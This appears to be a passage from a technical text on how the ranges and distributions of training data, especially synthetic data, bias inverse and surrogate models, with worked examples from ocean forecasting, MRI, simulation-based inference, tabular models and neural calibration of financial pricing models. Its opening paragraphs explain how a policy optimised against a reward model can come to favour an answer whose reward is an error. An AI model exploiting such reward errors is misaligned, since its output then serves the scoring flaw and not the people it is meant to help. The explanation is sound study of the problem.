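Suppose one answer in a million has a predicted reward of 10 and all the others have 0. If the reward of 10 is an error, the answer should stay rare. But its probability rises to about 2% with $\beta = 1$, and halving the penalty to $\beta = 0.5$ raises it to 99.8%.

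The penalty also measures distance from the original language model, whereas the reward model's errors depend on distance from the answers that people compared. These distances are similar if the compared answers came from the original language model. If they came from a different one, an answer can be typical of the original model and still be unlike the answers used to train the reward model.

### From test splits to deployed models

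In all these experiments, the researchers chose which data to withhold, and that choice can determine the result. Kobayashi and colleagues' second test of their approach, on the North Atlantic, shows this unusually clearly. A network received temperature at 400 points and salinity at 400 others, and predicted sea surface height, for which it had no direct measurements. The data covered 730 days, with 610 for training and 60 for testing.

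When the researchers chose the test days at random, the network's average error was 9.1%. Predicting the training average for each location gave an error of 37.7%, so the network appeared to be about four times better. But the ocean changes slowly, and every test day was within one or two days of a training day. When they instead tested on the last 60 days, which were 61 to 120 days after the end of the training period, the network's error was 41.1%, compared with 41.7% for the training average.

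A random split can thus make a model look useful when it has no measurable advantage two months later. The second split is closer to deployment, where all new data come after training, but it covers only one test period. Those days fell in November and December 2018, so the result mixes the effect of elapsed time with that of the season.

Experimenters also choose how often and how far inputs leave the training range. The heat-exchanger test had 25 cases on each side of the range, all about 15% outside it. In a working plant, most readings might stay in range for years until a failed pump pushes one far outside. The average error in use depends on how often such events happen, which can't be estimated from a designed test.

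An event that shifts an input may also change how the outputs depend on the inputs. In a real heat exchanger, for example, deposits on the walls could change both the operating conditions and the way heat reaches the fluid. A simulator with fixed settings rules this out because the same equations produce the training and test data.

Kobayashi and colleagues suspect a change of this kind in the ocean. They think the relationship the network learned goes out of date because sea-surface height has a slowly varying part that doesn't show up in the temperature and salinity readings. If they are right, the prediction could be wrong even for a reading that is within every training range and close to many training examples. They suggest recalibrating the network on recent data but have not measured how often that would be necessary.

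## How the chosen sampling interval shapes a model trained on synthetic data

The sampling interval a designer chooses determines which real inputs will later be in range. For an inverse model, it also changes the estimates at inputs well inside the range, and this effect is much easier to miss.

### Reasons for choosing the intervals

The most common reason for training on synthetic data is a shortage of observations. In *On deep calibration of (rough) stochastic volatility models*, Bayer, Horvath and colleagues (2019) note that the reliable historical record limits how many examples a network can have if it is trained on market data. Ten years of trading days give about 2,500 examples. They trained their own networks on 34,000 synthetic examples and could have made more. Synthetic examples also come with known parameters, which market prices lack. Afzali, Della Corte and Papapantoleon (2026)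 train on simulated data for this reason in *Shapley-Based Structural Analysis of Neural Calibration for Stochastic Volatility Models*.

The record may also leave out conditions that will matter later. Sridi and Bilokon (2023), in *Applying Deep Learning to Calibrate Stochastic Volatility Models*, argue that synthetic data let a network give accurate results in market states that have not yet happened. A surrogate searched by an optimiser also needs a wide training range, because the optimiser tries parameter values on its way to the best fit that no past calibration returned. A surrogate trained only around past values would have to extrapolate at each of these. A designer who trains on synthetic data can also keep all the real observations for validation.

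The right width for the sampling interval depends on why synthetic data is used. An interval that matches the historical record is enough to make up for a shortage of examples, but a wider one is needed if the model must handle states missing from the record or if an optimiser may search outside the recorded range.

### Uniform, stratified and data-matched draws

The simplest scheme draws each input independently and uniformly between its bounds. If an input's interval is cut into 1,000 equal slices, 1,000 such draws leave about 37% of the slices empty. Latin hypercube sampling prevents this by placing exactly one draw in each slice of every input and then combining the inputs' values at random. Afzali and colleagues use this method, as do several public collections of cosmological simulations. It covers each input's interval evenly, but 1,000 points are too few to fill a ten-dimensional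 input space, however they are arranged.

Data-matched sampling starts from observed cases. Gyori, Palombo and colleagues (2021), in *Training data distribution significantly impacts the estimation of tissue microstructure*, fitted a two-parameter model of brain tissue to scans of five healthy volunteers, which gave about 135,000 pairs of parameters. They estimated how densely these pairs fill the parameter space, then drew new pairs in proportion to that density. This keeps the correlation between the two parameters, which independent draws would remove. It also keeps any errors in the original fits and leaves out any tissue that healthy people don't have.

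### Why the interval acts as a prior

Suppose an inverse model $f$ receives an observation $y$ and returns an estimate of the parameter $\theta$ behind it. The designer draws $\theta$ from a distribution $\pi$, simulates $y$, and trains $f$ with squared error. Rödder, Hentschel and Engelke (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics*, write the quantity that this training tries to minimise as

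$$R(f) = \int \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[(f(y)-\theta)^2\big]\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Now fix one observation $y$ and ask which number $a$ the model should return for it. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta - a)^2 \mid y\big] = \operatorname{Var}(\theta \mid y) + \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid y] - a\big)^2 .$$

Only the second term depends on $a$, and it is zero when $a = \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid y]$. The ideal model therefore returns the average parameter among all the synthetic examples that could have produced $y$. By Bayes' theorem, the distribution of those parameters is

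$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(y \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta),$$

so the sampling distribution $\pi$ plays the part of a prior, meaning a belief about $\theta$ held before seeing the data. A designer who picks an interval for convenience has stated such a belief anyway, and the belief is that values outside the interval are impossible.

Take a parameter drawn uniformly from $[0, 1]$ and observed with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.3$. Given $y$, the parameter follows a normal distribution centred on $y$ and cut off at the ends of the interval. For an interval $[a, b]$ its mean is

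$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid y] = y + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(A) - \varphi(B)}{\Phi(B) - \Phi(A)}, \qquad A = \frac{a-y}{\sigma},\quad B = \frac{b-y}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its distribution function. Suppose the true value is 1.2 and the observation happens to be 1.2 as well. Then $A = -4$ and $B = -0.67$, the fraction is $-1.265$, and the ideal model returns $1.2 - 0.3 \times 1.265$, or about 0.82. With the interval $[0, 2]$ it returns about 1.20.

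| Observation | Ideal estimate, interval [0, 1] | Ideal estimate, interval [0, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| 3.0 | 0.96 | 1.92 |

The calculation assumes a perfectly trained network, so the error at 1.2 does not come from poor training. Checking whether the observation lies within the range of the model's training inputs would not catch the error either, because noise pushes about 4.5% of the synthetic observations above 1.2. At an observation of 0.9, the estimates from the two intervals differ by 0.18, even though both intervals include 0.9 as a possible parameter value.

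The narrow interval also makes the answer look more certain. At $y = 1.2$ the standard deviation of $\theta$ is about 0.15 under $[0, 1]$ and 0.30 under $[0, 2]$. Better measurements don't help, because the estimate from the model trained on $[0, 1]$ converges on the nearest edge of the interval. Averaging 100 readings would reduce the noise to 0.03, and that model would then return 0.996 with a tiny standard deviation.

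The last row of the table differs from the others because, under the narrow interval, fewer than one synthetic observation in a trillion would exceed 3, so no training set would contain one. The ideal answer is 0.96, but a real network would have to extrapolate to produce it, and the output would depend on the network's form.

Rödder and colleagues split the error of a trained network into the error of this ideal estimator, an error from the network's limited flexibility, and an error from the finite number of simulations. They give conditions under which all three go to zero as simulations and observations accumulate, which is reassuring for designers whose intervals contain the true parameter value. But $R(f)$ is an average over $\pi$, which gives zero weight to parameter values outside the interval, so the theorem would hold even if the network performed very badly there.

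A forward model doesn't have this problem. If it is trained with squared error, its best prediction is the average observation for a given parameter, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta]$, which doesn't depend on the distribution the designer drew $\theta$ from. The interval affects only where a finite network has enough examples to be accurate.

Liao, Coelho and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of the training set on supervised-learning parameter estimation*, measured how the sampling interval affects a model's estimates. They trained polynomial regressors to recover tissue parameters from simulated brain scans. They drew the training parameters from a box and moved one of its bounds in six steps covering 20% of the physical range, while keeping the test set fixed. They plotted the average estimate against the average of the training distribution. A slope of 0 would mean that the interval has no effect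 on the average estimate, and a slope of 1 would mean that the average estimate shifts by as much as the training average.

A short calculation shows what to expect. If the regressor is a straight line and the training values have variance $\tau^2$, sliding the interval without changing its width moves the estimates by a fraction

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

of the shift. For the interval $[0, 1]$ and noise of 0.3, that is 0.52. Liao and colleagues found the same dependence on noise. The slopes rose towards 1 as the signal got weaker, and for one parameter the estimates had lost all sensitivity to the measurement at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 10. Between ratios of 20 and 50, the realistic range for such scans, the slopes levelled off without reaching zero. A scan of a healthy volunteer gave similar values, so the effect isn't peculiar to simulated signals.

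### Wide intervals against realistic ones

The case for wide, uniform sampling is that an interval that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too wide. A model trained on too narrow an interval is wrong for every real case outside it, and neither more simulations from that interval nor a larger network will fix this. Those cases may also be the ones that matter most, such as diseased tissue or a market in crisis, and historical data are a poor guide to them. If a designer matches the sampling to past observations, the model learns to pull unusual cases towards the usual ones, which defeats the purpose of measuring them.

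Bayer and colleagues call it wasteful to use resources on option maturities of hundreds of years. They recommend choosing realistic distributions for the inputs, though they used uniform intervals themselves. The waste grows quickly with the number of inputs. Doubling the width of one input's interval leaves half of the draws in the original range, but doubling ten leaves one draw in 1,024. Many of the others will be combinations that never occur, because independent draws ignore the correlations between inputs. In their practical guide, *Simulation-Based Inference*, Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) warn that a broad prior can make the results less accurate when the number of simulations is fixed.

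A wider sampling interval has a second drawback, which no amount of training removes. Suppose every real parameter lies between 0 and 1. In the example above, the ideal model for $[0, 1]$ then has a root-mean-square error of about 0.21, and the ideal model for $[0, 2]$ has an error of about 0.26. The error is larger for the wider interval because that model's estimates also account for values that never occur. Only less noisy observations would close the gap.

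Uniform sampling also implies a choice of scale, as Deistler and colleagues point out. Two designers could both describe their sampling as uniform over the interval from 0.01 to 1 but distribute their examples differently. Drawing the parameter itself uniformly puts 91% of the examples above 0.1, while drawing its logarithm uniformly puts half of them there.

Much of the dispute goes away if the designer chooses the region to simulate separately from the prior. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the distribution that supplies the simulations and $\pi$ the intended prior. Weighting each example's loss by $\pi(\theta)/\tilde\pi(\theta)$ trains the model to approximate the answer under $\pi$, so the designer can simulate widely while still treating extreme values as rare. The weights can't create examples where $\tilde\pi$ is zero, so the simulated region has to include every value that $\pi$ allows. The designer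 also still has to decide how rare the extreme values are.

### Estimating brain tissue from MRI

Gyori and colleagues ran the most complete controlled comparison of the two approaches. Their tissue model has two unknowns: the fraction of the volume made up of thin cylinders (from 0 to 1) and the speed at which water diffuses along them (from 0 to 3 µm²/ms). A formula gives the scanner signal for any pair of values, so they could simulate as many labelled examples as they liked.

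They drew 524,288 pairs from each of several distributions. One was uniform over the full ranges, another matched the healthy volunteers, and a third took half of its pairs from each. On each they trained networks of the same design, then tested them on 441 pairs spread evenly over the parameter space, with 10,000 noisy signals per pair. They also fitted the formula to each signal directly by non-linear least squares, which involves no training distribution. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 25, the results for the volume fraction were:

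| Method | Average bias | Average standard deviation | Average root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares fitting | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Network, uniform sampling | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.064 |
| Network, healthy-brain sampling | 0.102 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
| Network, half of each | 0.037 | 0.048 | 0.066 |

The network trained on healthy brains had the most consistent estimates but the largest errors, with three times the bias of the uniform network. Plots of the bias showed "sinks", regions towards which the estimates for nearby parameters drifted. One of this network's sinks lay near the densest part of its training data, as would be expected of an average over training examples.

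For the healthy-brain network, however, sinks appeared even when neither the training nor the test signals contained noise. The prior can't have caused these, because a noise-free signal almost always determines both parameters. More likely, the network had too few examples in the sparse regions to fit the inverse accurately.

The table makes the uniform network look somewhat better than it is, because the evenly spaced test grid matches that network's training distribution. A hospital that scans mostly healthy people would weight the grid differently. The mixed network is perhaps the more useful result, since replacing half of the healthy examples with uniform ones removed nearly all of the excess bias.

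Results for specific kinds of abnormal tissue were less consistent. At the same noise level, the healthy-brain network was the least accurate on tissue with very slow diffusion, as expected, but on values typical of multiple sclerosis lesions, the uniform network was the slightly inaccurate one. At a much lower signal-to-noise ratio of 5, all three networks substantially overestimated diffusion in tissue resembling the white matter of somewhat older people, which moved the estimates closer to the young volunteers' values.

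Gyori and colleagues then placed a patch of this older tissue in a simulated brain. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 25, every method showed the patch. At 5, none did. The least-squares map was visibly noisy, but the networks' maps were smooth and looked trustworthy, so someone choosing a method by eye would have picked a network. Uniform sampling reduced this danger but didn't remove it, so covering the whole parameter space doesn't by itself make an estimate reliable when the signal is weak.

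### Simulation-based inference near and beyond the edge

Many scientists want a full distribution over the parameters instead of one estimate. Neural posterior estimation, a form of simulation-based inference, trains a network on simulated pairs of parameters $\theta$ and observations $y$ to output $p(\theta \mid y)$. The sampling interval again acts as a prior. The estimated posterior can also be unreliable when the simulator was very unlikely to produce the observation.

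Deistler and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated ball throw, in which the network infers the angle from the distance. A gust of wind that the simulator doesn't include can carry the ball farther than any simulated throw. They warn that the network can then behave erratically and return a distribution unrelated to the true angle, rather than the angle that fits the longest simulated throw or a very uncertain answer. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) contrasts such networks with older methods that compute the likelihood of the data under each parameter value. When the model is wrong, the older methods converge on the parameters that bring it closest to the truth, so their answer is wrong but still has a meaning. A posterior network extrapolates when it is given an observation outside the range of its training simulations.

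Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026), in *Don't Cut Corners*, studied the milder case of observations near the edge. Edges matter more as parameters are added, because the share of uniform draws within a twentieth of the interval's width from an edge rises from 10% with one parameter to 65% with ten. Tirapongprasert and Ho compared uniform sampling of a box with sampling that adds thinning tails beyond it, and reweighted the examples so that every network was trained for the same prior. They scored each network by the error rate of a classifier trained to tell the network's samples from those of a trusted reference, so 0.5 is the best score.

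The first test had two parameters, a training box from −1 to 1 and a normal prior that extends past it. For an observation generated at (0.8, 0.8), the reference estimate of the second parameter was 1.09 ± 0.30, which is mostly outside the box. The network trained on the box gave 0.78 ± 0.21 and scored 0.27, while the networks with tails gave between 0.94 and 1.01 and scored 0.42 to 0.44. Cutting the reference distribution off at 1 would give a mean of 0.79, so the interval alone explains nearly all of the shift in the box-trained network. But all five networks also underestimated the first parameter, which lay well inside the box, so the interval doesn't explain all of the error.

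With four parameters, neither raising the number of simulations from 500 to 10,000 nor making the network eight times as wide helped the box-trained network much. This is consistent with the derivation above, because more draws from the same box leave the prior unchanged. A plain wider box worked about as well as smooth tails at moderate widths, but smooth tails worked better when the padding was very wide.

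Padding also helped slightly when the prior stopped at the edge of the box. That is harder to explain, because simulations outside the box then have zero weight in the loss.

The drawback of padding appears as the number of parameters grows. With tails of fixed width and 3,000 simulations, 59% fell outside the box at four parameters, and padding still gave better results everywhere. At eight parameters, 83% fell outside, and padding improved results near the edge but worsened them in the middle. At twelve, only about 200 simulations were left in the box, and the advantage was gone. A shorter earlier version of the work, *Learning at the Edge* (2026), had found the advantage intact at sixteen parameters in a somewhat different set-up, so there is no universal limit.

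They also inferred cosmological parameters from the way matter clusters in space. This measurement mainly determines a combination of the density of matter and the expansion rate, leaving a long, thin range of pairs that fit almost equally well. Box-trained networks did worst along that range. This suggests that parameters the data constrain weakly need the widest sampling intervals, because their plausible values spread farthest and reach the edge first.

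A designer can also set a range unintentionally, through the size of the training data sets. *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling* (2026) considers networks that accept data sets of any size but were trained only on small ones. In a well-behaved problem, 100 times as much data should make the uncertainty ten times smaller, but a network will not necessarily continue that pattern beyond the sizes it was trained on. The paper builds the expected shrinkage into the way the network represents the parameters, so the network has less to extrapolate.

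### Models trained on synthetic tasks

Tabular foundation models extend the same idea from parameters to entire data sets. A designer writes a program that invents random processes, uses each one to fill a table, and trains a single network on huge numbers of these tables. The user later supplies a real table and a new row, and the network predicts the missing value without further training. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which introduces models of this type, gives the ideal prediction as

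$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi ,$$

where $D$ is the user's table, $x^*$ the new row and $\phi$ a data-generating process. This is the same average as before, taken over processes in place of parameter values. The paper draws the matching conclusion that such a model works well to the extent that the real table resembles those from the prior.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabularMath*, tested what happens when the answers leave the range of the user's table. They turned school and competition mathematics problems into 114 small programs, such as a price with a discount and a tax, and used each program to fill a table without noise. In one test they held out rows at random. In the other they held out the fifth of the rows with the largest answers. For the 100 school problems, with 102 training rows each, the results were:

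| Method | Exact answers, random rows | Exact answers, largest fifth | Median $R^2$, largest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| XGBoost | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| Quadratic polynomial | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| Symbolic regression | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |
| Language model (GPT-OSS-120B) | 49.6% | 39.2% | −1.25 |

An answer counts as exact if it rounds to the right whole number, and a negative $R^2$ means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average of the held-out answers. TabPFN had a median $R^2$ of 0.999 on the random rows. On the largest fifth, it roughly followed the trend, and none of the other eight tabular methods did so at this table size. TabPFN did better here than on the sine function, where it failed badly, probably because most of these calculations continue in the same direction.

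In 82% of the held-out cases, every main input was within its own training range. The answers were large because several inputs were moderately high at once, a combination the training rows left out. Increasing the table from 128 to 2,048 rows raised TabPFN's share of exact answers by 22.5 percentage points on random rows, but by only 0.4 points on the fifth of rows with the largest answers. Symbolic regression recovered most of the rules from the same rows, so the data contained enough information to learn them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the tabular models lack the right built-in assumptions.

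Whole-number accuracy is a harsh measure for a model that predicts trends, because an error of one unit hardly matters in a sales forecast, though it does in a tax bill. The language model's prompt also included the column names and a label identifying the problem in a well-known public collection, so the model may have recognised some of the problems rather than solved them from the numbers.

Wider synthetic training can produce a model that works on tasks outside its training range. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers to predict a linear function's next value from a few examples. Those trained on a narrow range of functions learned a solution that worked only for similar functions. Above a certain level of diversity, the transformers learned one that worked for all linear functions, and nonlinear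 problems showed similar transitions. So the error outside the sampled region need not grow steadily from its edge. But these results concern new functions from a simple family, and finding the level of diversity at which the transition occurs takes an experiment.

*Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) lists three separate choices in creating synthetic data for models that output formulas: which expressions to include, what interval to evaluate them over, and how to place the points within that interval. If users know only that a model was trained on millions of formulas, they know something about the first choice but nothing about the interval or the placement of points.

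### Why a test set from the same intervals cannot reveal the problem

Designers usually generate one large synthetic data set and hold part of it back for testing. The error on the held-back part estimates $R(f)$, the same average over $\pi$ that training minimised. This test can reveal that a network is too small or has memorised its examples, but not that the interval is too narrow, because the test data contain no parameters outside it.

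Testing on values drawn from $[0, 1]$ can even lead to choosing the wrong model. In the example, the narrow model has the lower error on such values, 0.21 against 0.26 for the other model. But at a true value of 1.2, its error is at least 0.2 because it never returns more than 1. Bayer and colleagues found a related failure in an inverse network that did well on held-out surfaces from its own simulator but poorly on surfaces from a different volatility model.

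Some checks bring in outside information. A designer can simulate a second test set from wider intervals and report the error at each parameter value instead of one average, as Gyori and colleagues do in their bias plots. This shows how the estimates degrade outside the training intervals, provided the simulator is still valid there. Deistler and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, which compares the simulated observations with the real ones before any training. It would catch the ball thrown farther than any simulated one but miss the observation of 1.2, which looks like an ordinary simulated value.

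Liao and colleagues moved a bound of the sampling interval and retrained the model. This test can be used on real observations whose true parameters are unknown. When the upper bound is raised from 1 to 2, the estimate for the same observation rises from 0.82 to 1.20, so the first estimate came largely from the interval.

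## Back-tests on market data: neural networks that calibrate pricing models

Banks use pricing models to value contracts that have no quoted price. These models have a few parameters that nobody can observe directly, so banks calibrate them, usually every day, to the prices of contracts that do trade. In the simplest case, a bank fits one parameter to one quoted price. Suppose a share costs 100, interest rates are zero, and a one-year option gives its owner the right to buy the share at 100. The Black–Scholes formula prices this option at about $0.4 \times 100 \times \sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the share's volatility, the typical size of its yearly movements. A quoted price of 8 therefore corresponds to a volatility of 20%. Traders call this the option's implied volatility and often quote it instead of the price.

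Real calibrations have many more quotes than parameters. If another option on the same share implies a volatility of 22%, no single $\sigma$ fits both quotes, so the bank has to choose the value with the smallest total error. Finding that value can mean pricing hundreds of contracts thousands of times, which is slow when each price needs a simulation. With a neural network, the bank can do the slow computation in advance by training the network on synthetic examples.

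### Direct and two-step networks

The direct method trains an inverse model to turn the day's quotes into parameters. The two-step method trains a forward model to price contracts, and an optimiser then searches for the parameters that fit the quotes best.

Liu, Borovykh and colleagues (2019), in *A neural network-based framework for financial model calibration*, developed a two-step version that later studies adopted. After training the network, they froze it and searched for the inputs that best fit the market quotes. This search can use any number of quotes, whereas a direct network usually needs the same set every day. They also plotted the calibration error for the Heston model, in which volatility varies at random. The error changed sharply with the starting variance but hardly at all with the speed at which the variance returns to its average. Very different speeds can therefore fit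 the same quotes almost equally well, so a search can drift far in that direction.

A forward network imitates a pricing formula, which stays the same when markets change. A market change therefore makes the network unreliable only if the search reaches inputs that the training examples did not cover. A direct network has the same problem, but its answers also depend on the mix of synthetic examples it was trained on, which acts as a prior.

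In a back-test, researchers build the method with data up to some date, apply it to the days that followed, and measure how far the calibrated model's prices are from the quotes. They also run an ordinary optimiser on the same days for comparison, because some of the error comes from the pricing model itself.

### Sterling swaptions from 2013 to 2016

In 2017, Hernandez, in *Model calibration with neural networks*, back-tested the direct method on sterling swaptions. A swaption is an option to enter an interest-rate swap, in which two parties exchange fixed interest payments for floating ones. The pricing model was the one-factor Hull–White model,

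$$dr_t = (\theta(t) - \alpha r_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the short-term interest rate and $W_t$ is a source of random shocks. The function $\theta(t)$ is set to match the day's yield curve, which gives interest rates for different maturities. That leaves two parameters to calibrate, $\alpha$ and $\sigma$. The network received 156 swaption quotes and 44 points on the yield curve, and returned the two parameters.

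The record ran from January 2013 to June 2016 and contained 891 daily observations, about a hundredth of what Hernandez thought the network needed. Training on past calibrations would also have used up the data needed for the back-test. Hernandez therefore generated 150,000 synthetic examples as follows:

1. Calibrate the model to each day in a chosen window with an ordinary optimiser. Record the parameters, the yield curve and the error that remains on each of the 156 swaptions.
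2. Take logarithms of the parameters and rescale all these quantities to mean 0 and variance 1. Compress the yield curve to the few components that account for 99.5% of its variation.
3. Estimate the covariance of the parameters, the curve components and the errors.
4. Draw random vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance, and reverse the transformations.
5. Price the 156 swaptions with each drawn set of parameters and its yield curve, and apply the drawn errors.

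The synthetic quotes include errors because a model with two parameters can't match 156 real quotes exactly, but would perfectly fit any synthetic set generated without errors. Adding the errors improved the results inside the window.

Hernandez trained one network on samples based on January 2013 to June 2014, and another on samples based on January 2013 to June 2015. Each performed well for six months to a year after its window ended, and then its calibration became significantly worse. The article's main text, however, gives the good period as about six months. The first network could be tested on almost two years of later data and the second on only about eleven months, so the evidence on what happens after a year comes from the first network alone, in one market.

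A possible explanation is that the market moved outside the training ranges, although the sampled ranges were quite wide. The largest of 150,000 normal draws is typically more than four standard deviations above the mean, so any one of the rescaled quantities would have had to move a long way to leave its range.

A change in correlations could have done the damage with much smaller moves. Suppose that two of the sampled quantities have a correlation of 0.9. Then suppose that one rises by a standard deviation while the other falls by a standard deviation. Neither value is at all unusual, but the combination is. The share of draws at least that far from the centre, once distance takes the correlation into account, is

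$$e^{-10} \approx 0.000045,$$

or about 7 of the 150,000, and those are scattered in all directions. The network would have almost no examples near the new market state, even though every input was comfortably within its range.

The back-test can't separate these two explanations. Hernandez says the covariance matrix has important consequences for the results, but that matrix determines both how far the samples spread and how they move together. Testing two further sets of samples would help, one with the old correlations and doubled standard deviations, and the other with the old standard deviations and the later period's correlations. If the wider samples removed the later errors, the original range was probably too narrow. If the new correlations removed them, the inputs had probably moved to a part of the box that had no samples.

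The correlations may also have been inaccurate from the start. The 156 errors and two parameters alone have more than 12,500 distinct variances and covariances, and the first window had only about 360 days of data for estimating them. Consecutive days are similar, so these data contain less information than 360 independent observations would.

Hernandez considers the deterioration manageable, because training takes about an hour and a bank can repeat it. A bank could also occasionally run the traditional calibration in parallel as a check. In *Model Calibration with Neural Networks*, a set of slides with the same title as the article, Hernandez used a two-factor version of the model with five parameters and retrained the network every two months on samples based on the previous year. This schedule keeps the correlations current, but a sudden change between training dates would still make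 the network less accurate, and a one-year window excludes any crisis more than a year old.

The slides also report a test that replaced the normal distribution with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a distribution from examples. The autoencoder can reproduce curved or lopsided relationships that a covariance matrix misses, but it still learns them from the same few hundred days.

At the end of the article, Hernandez suggests deliberately varying the correlations so that the samples include possible future markets. The samples would need enough examples of each market state, but not in the proportions in which the states will occur. This is right about coverage but slightly too optimistic for a direct network, because the proportions also affect its estimates whenever the quotes leave some doubt about the parameters. That effect may be small with 156 quotes and two parameters,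 but it would grow with more parameters or fewer quotes.

### Euro swaptions and seven sampling intervals

In *Deep calibration of financial models*, Büchel, Kratochwil and colleagues (2021) tested the two-step method against a large bank's calibration system. They used a seven-parameter version of the Trolle–Schwartz model, in which the volatility of interest rates changes randomly. Their data covered about 800 euro swaptions a day over 439 trading days, from January 2019 to September 2020. This gave more than 350,000 prices but only 439 sets of parameters, one for each day, which is too few to train a network that takes the parameters as inputs.

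They therefore created 12,000 synthetic trading days with 800 swaptions each, 9.6 million in total, and priced them with the model's own formula. They drew each parameter uniformly from an interval. The table compares these intervals with the values the bank's system had produced. The last column gives the share of uniform draws that fall within the observed range.

| Parameter | Observed range | Sampling interval | Draws within observed range |
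|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa$, speed at which the variance returns to its average | 0.0031 to 2.80 | 0.005 to 3 | 93% |
| $\theta$, long-run variance | 0.037 to 3.89 | 0.01 to 4.0 | 97% |
| $\sigma$, volatility of the variance | 0.24 to 1.73 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 78% |
| $\rho$, correlation of rates and volatility | −0.047 to 0.60 | −0.50 to 0.80 | 50% |
| $\alpha_0$, shape of the volatility curve | 0.00001 to 0.006 | 0.00001 to 0.008 | 75% |
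| $\alpha_1$, shape of the volatility curve | 0.0007 to 0.005 | 0.0005 to 0.005 | 96% |
| $\gamma$, shape of the volatility curve | 0.048 to 0.089 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 46% |

The parameters are drawn independently, so the share of draws that falls within all seven observed ranges is the product of the last column, about 11%, even though no single interval looks extravagant. Of the 12,000 synthetic days, roughly 1,400 have parameters within the ranges of the bank's calibrations. The intervals for $\rho$ and $\gamma$ account for most of the reduction, since only 23% of the draws fall within the observed ranges for both.

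Büchel and colleagues used samples that include parameter combinations that had not occurred. They also drew the yield curves separately from the parameters, mixing about 3,700 historical curves from eight currencies with 20,000 artificial ones. If the correlation between two parameters, or between a parameter and the curve, changed, the new combinations would therefore still fall inside the sampled region. Hernandez's samples were correlated, so a similar change could produce combinations outside the region they covered.

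The sampling interval for $\kappa$ is too short. Its minimum is 0.005, but the lowest observed value is 0.0031, so the bank's own value was out of range on at least one day. The difference is only 0.06% of the interval's width and probably matters little. Over 20 years, the longest option term in the data, the variance closes about 10% of the gap to its long-run level at $\kappa = 0.005$ and about 6% at 0.0031. The intervals for $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ each have no margin at one end, because the sampled minimum for $\alpha_0$ equals the observed minimum and the sampled maximum for $\alpha_1$ equals the observed maximum.

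The observed ranges depend on the optimiser as well as the market. The bank's system uses a local optimiser, which can stop at a solution that is better only than those near it, and on some days it returned values exactly at limits the bank had imposed. Its estimate of $\kappa$ fell to 0.04 in mid-January 2020 and then rose to 2.5 in the spring. The network was fast enough for a global search, which tries solutions throughout the parameter space, and the resulting estimates were much steadier, with about the same fit. An interval based on past calibrations can therefore be wide because the local optimiser moved between parameter values that fit the quotes about equally well.

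### Error on synthetic days and on real ones

To test the network as a pricing formula, Büchel and colleagues fed it the bank's historical parameters and yield curves, then compared its prices with those from the bank's implementation of the same model. The comparison uses no market quotes, so it measures only the network's approximation error.

| Test data | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
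|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic days | $1.80 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.45 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Historical parameters, January 2019 to April 2020 | $5.47 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.98 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Historical parameters, May to September 2020 | $2.48 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.65 \times 10^{-4}$ |

In the earlier period, the mean squared error was three times as large as on the synthetic test days. The mean absolute error rose by only 22%, which suggests that a minority of large errors caused most of the increase in squared error. A test set drawn from the same intervals as the training data did not reveal them. The errors are small compared with the prices, which range from 0 to 0.64, but they are not negligible compared with the error that calibration tries to reduce. The bank's fitted prices had a mean squared error of $1.36 \times 10^{-6}$ against market quotes in that period, and the network's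 approximation error was about 40% as large.

This makes possible the selection effect described earlier, in which a search settles where the surrogate's errors happen to be favourable. Büchel and colleagues guard against it by putting the parameters found with the network back into the exact formula and comparing the resulting prices with the market. The fit stayed close to the bank's throughout and was better in some months of 2019. The check takes little computing time here because the exact formula is fast. It would take longer for a model that needs a long simulation, but each calibration would require only one simulation run instead of thousands.

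Büchel and colleagues describe only the later period, May to September 2020, as truly out of time. They had used none of its parameters or yield curves to design the synthetic data. The network's error was lower than in the earlier period, and its fit to the market was almost identical to the bank's, with mean squared errors of $1.63 \times 10^{-6}$ and $1.61 \times 10^{-6}$.

Although these days were new, every observed parameter value in the paper's table lies within its sampling interval, with one minor exception, the lowest $\kappa$. A new date matters to a forward network only if it brings new inputs. The test therefore shows that the intervals were wide enough for those five months, which is useful to a bank, but it doesn't show what the network would do outside those intervals.

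Five months is also shorter than the period over which Hernandez's direct network worked well. There are good reasons to expect the two-step method to work well for longer, but this comparison can't confirm that it does.

The most demanding weeks in the record came in March 2020, when the pandemic reached financial markets, and both methods fitted the market much worse that month. The bank's system used the exact formula, so most of the misfit came from the Trolle–Schwartz model rather than the network. The gap between the two methods was also widest then, although Büchel and colleagues judge it small. The data used to set the intervals included those weeks, so a stricter test would have fixed the intervals in February 2020 and then run the network through March.

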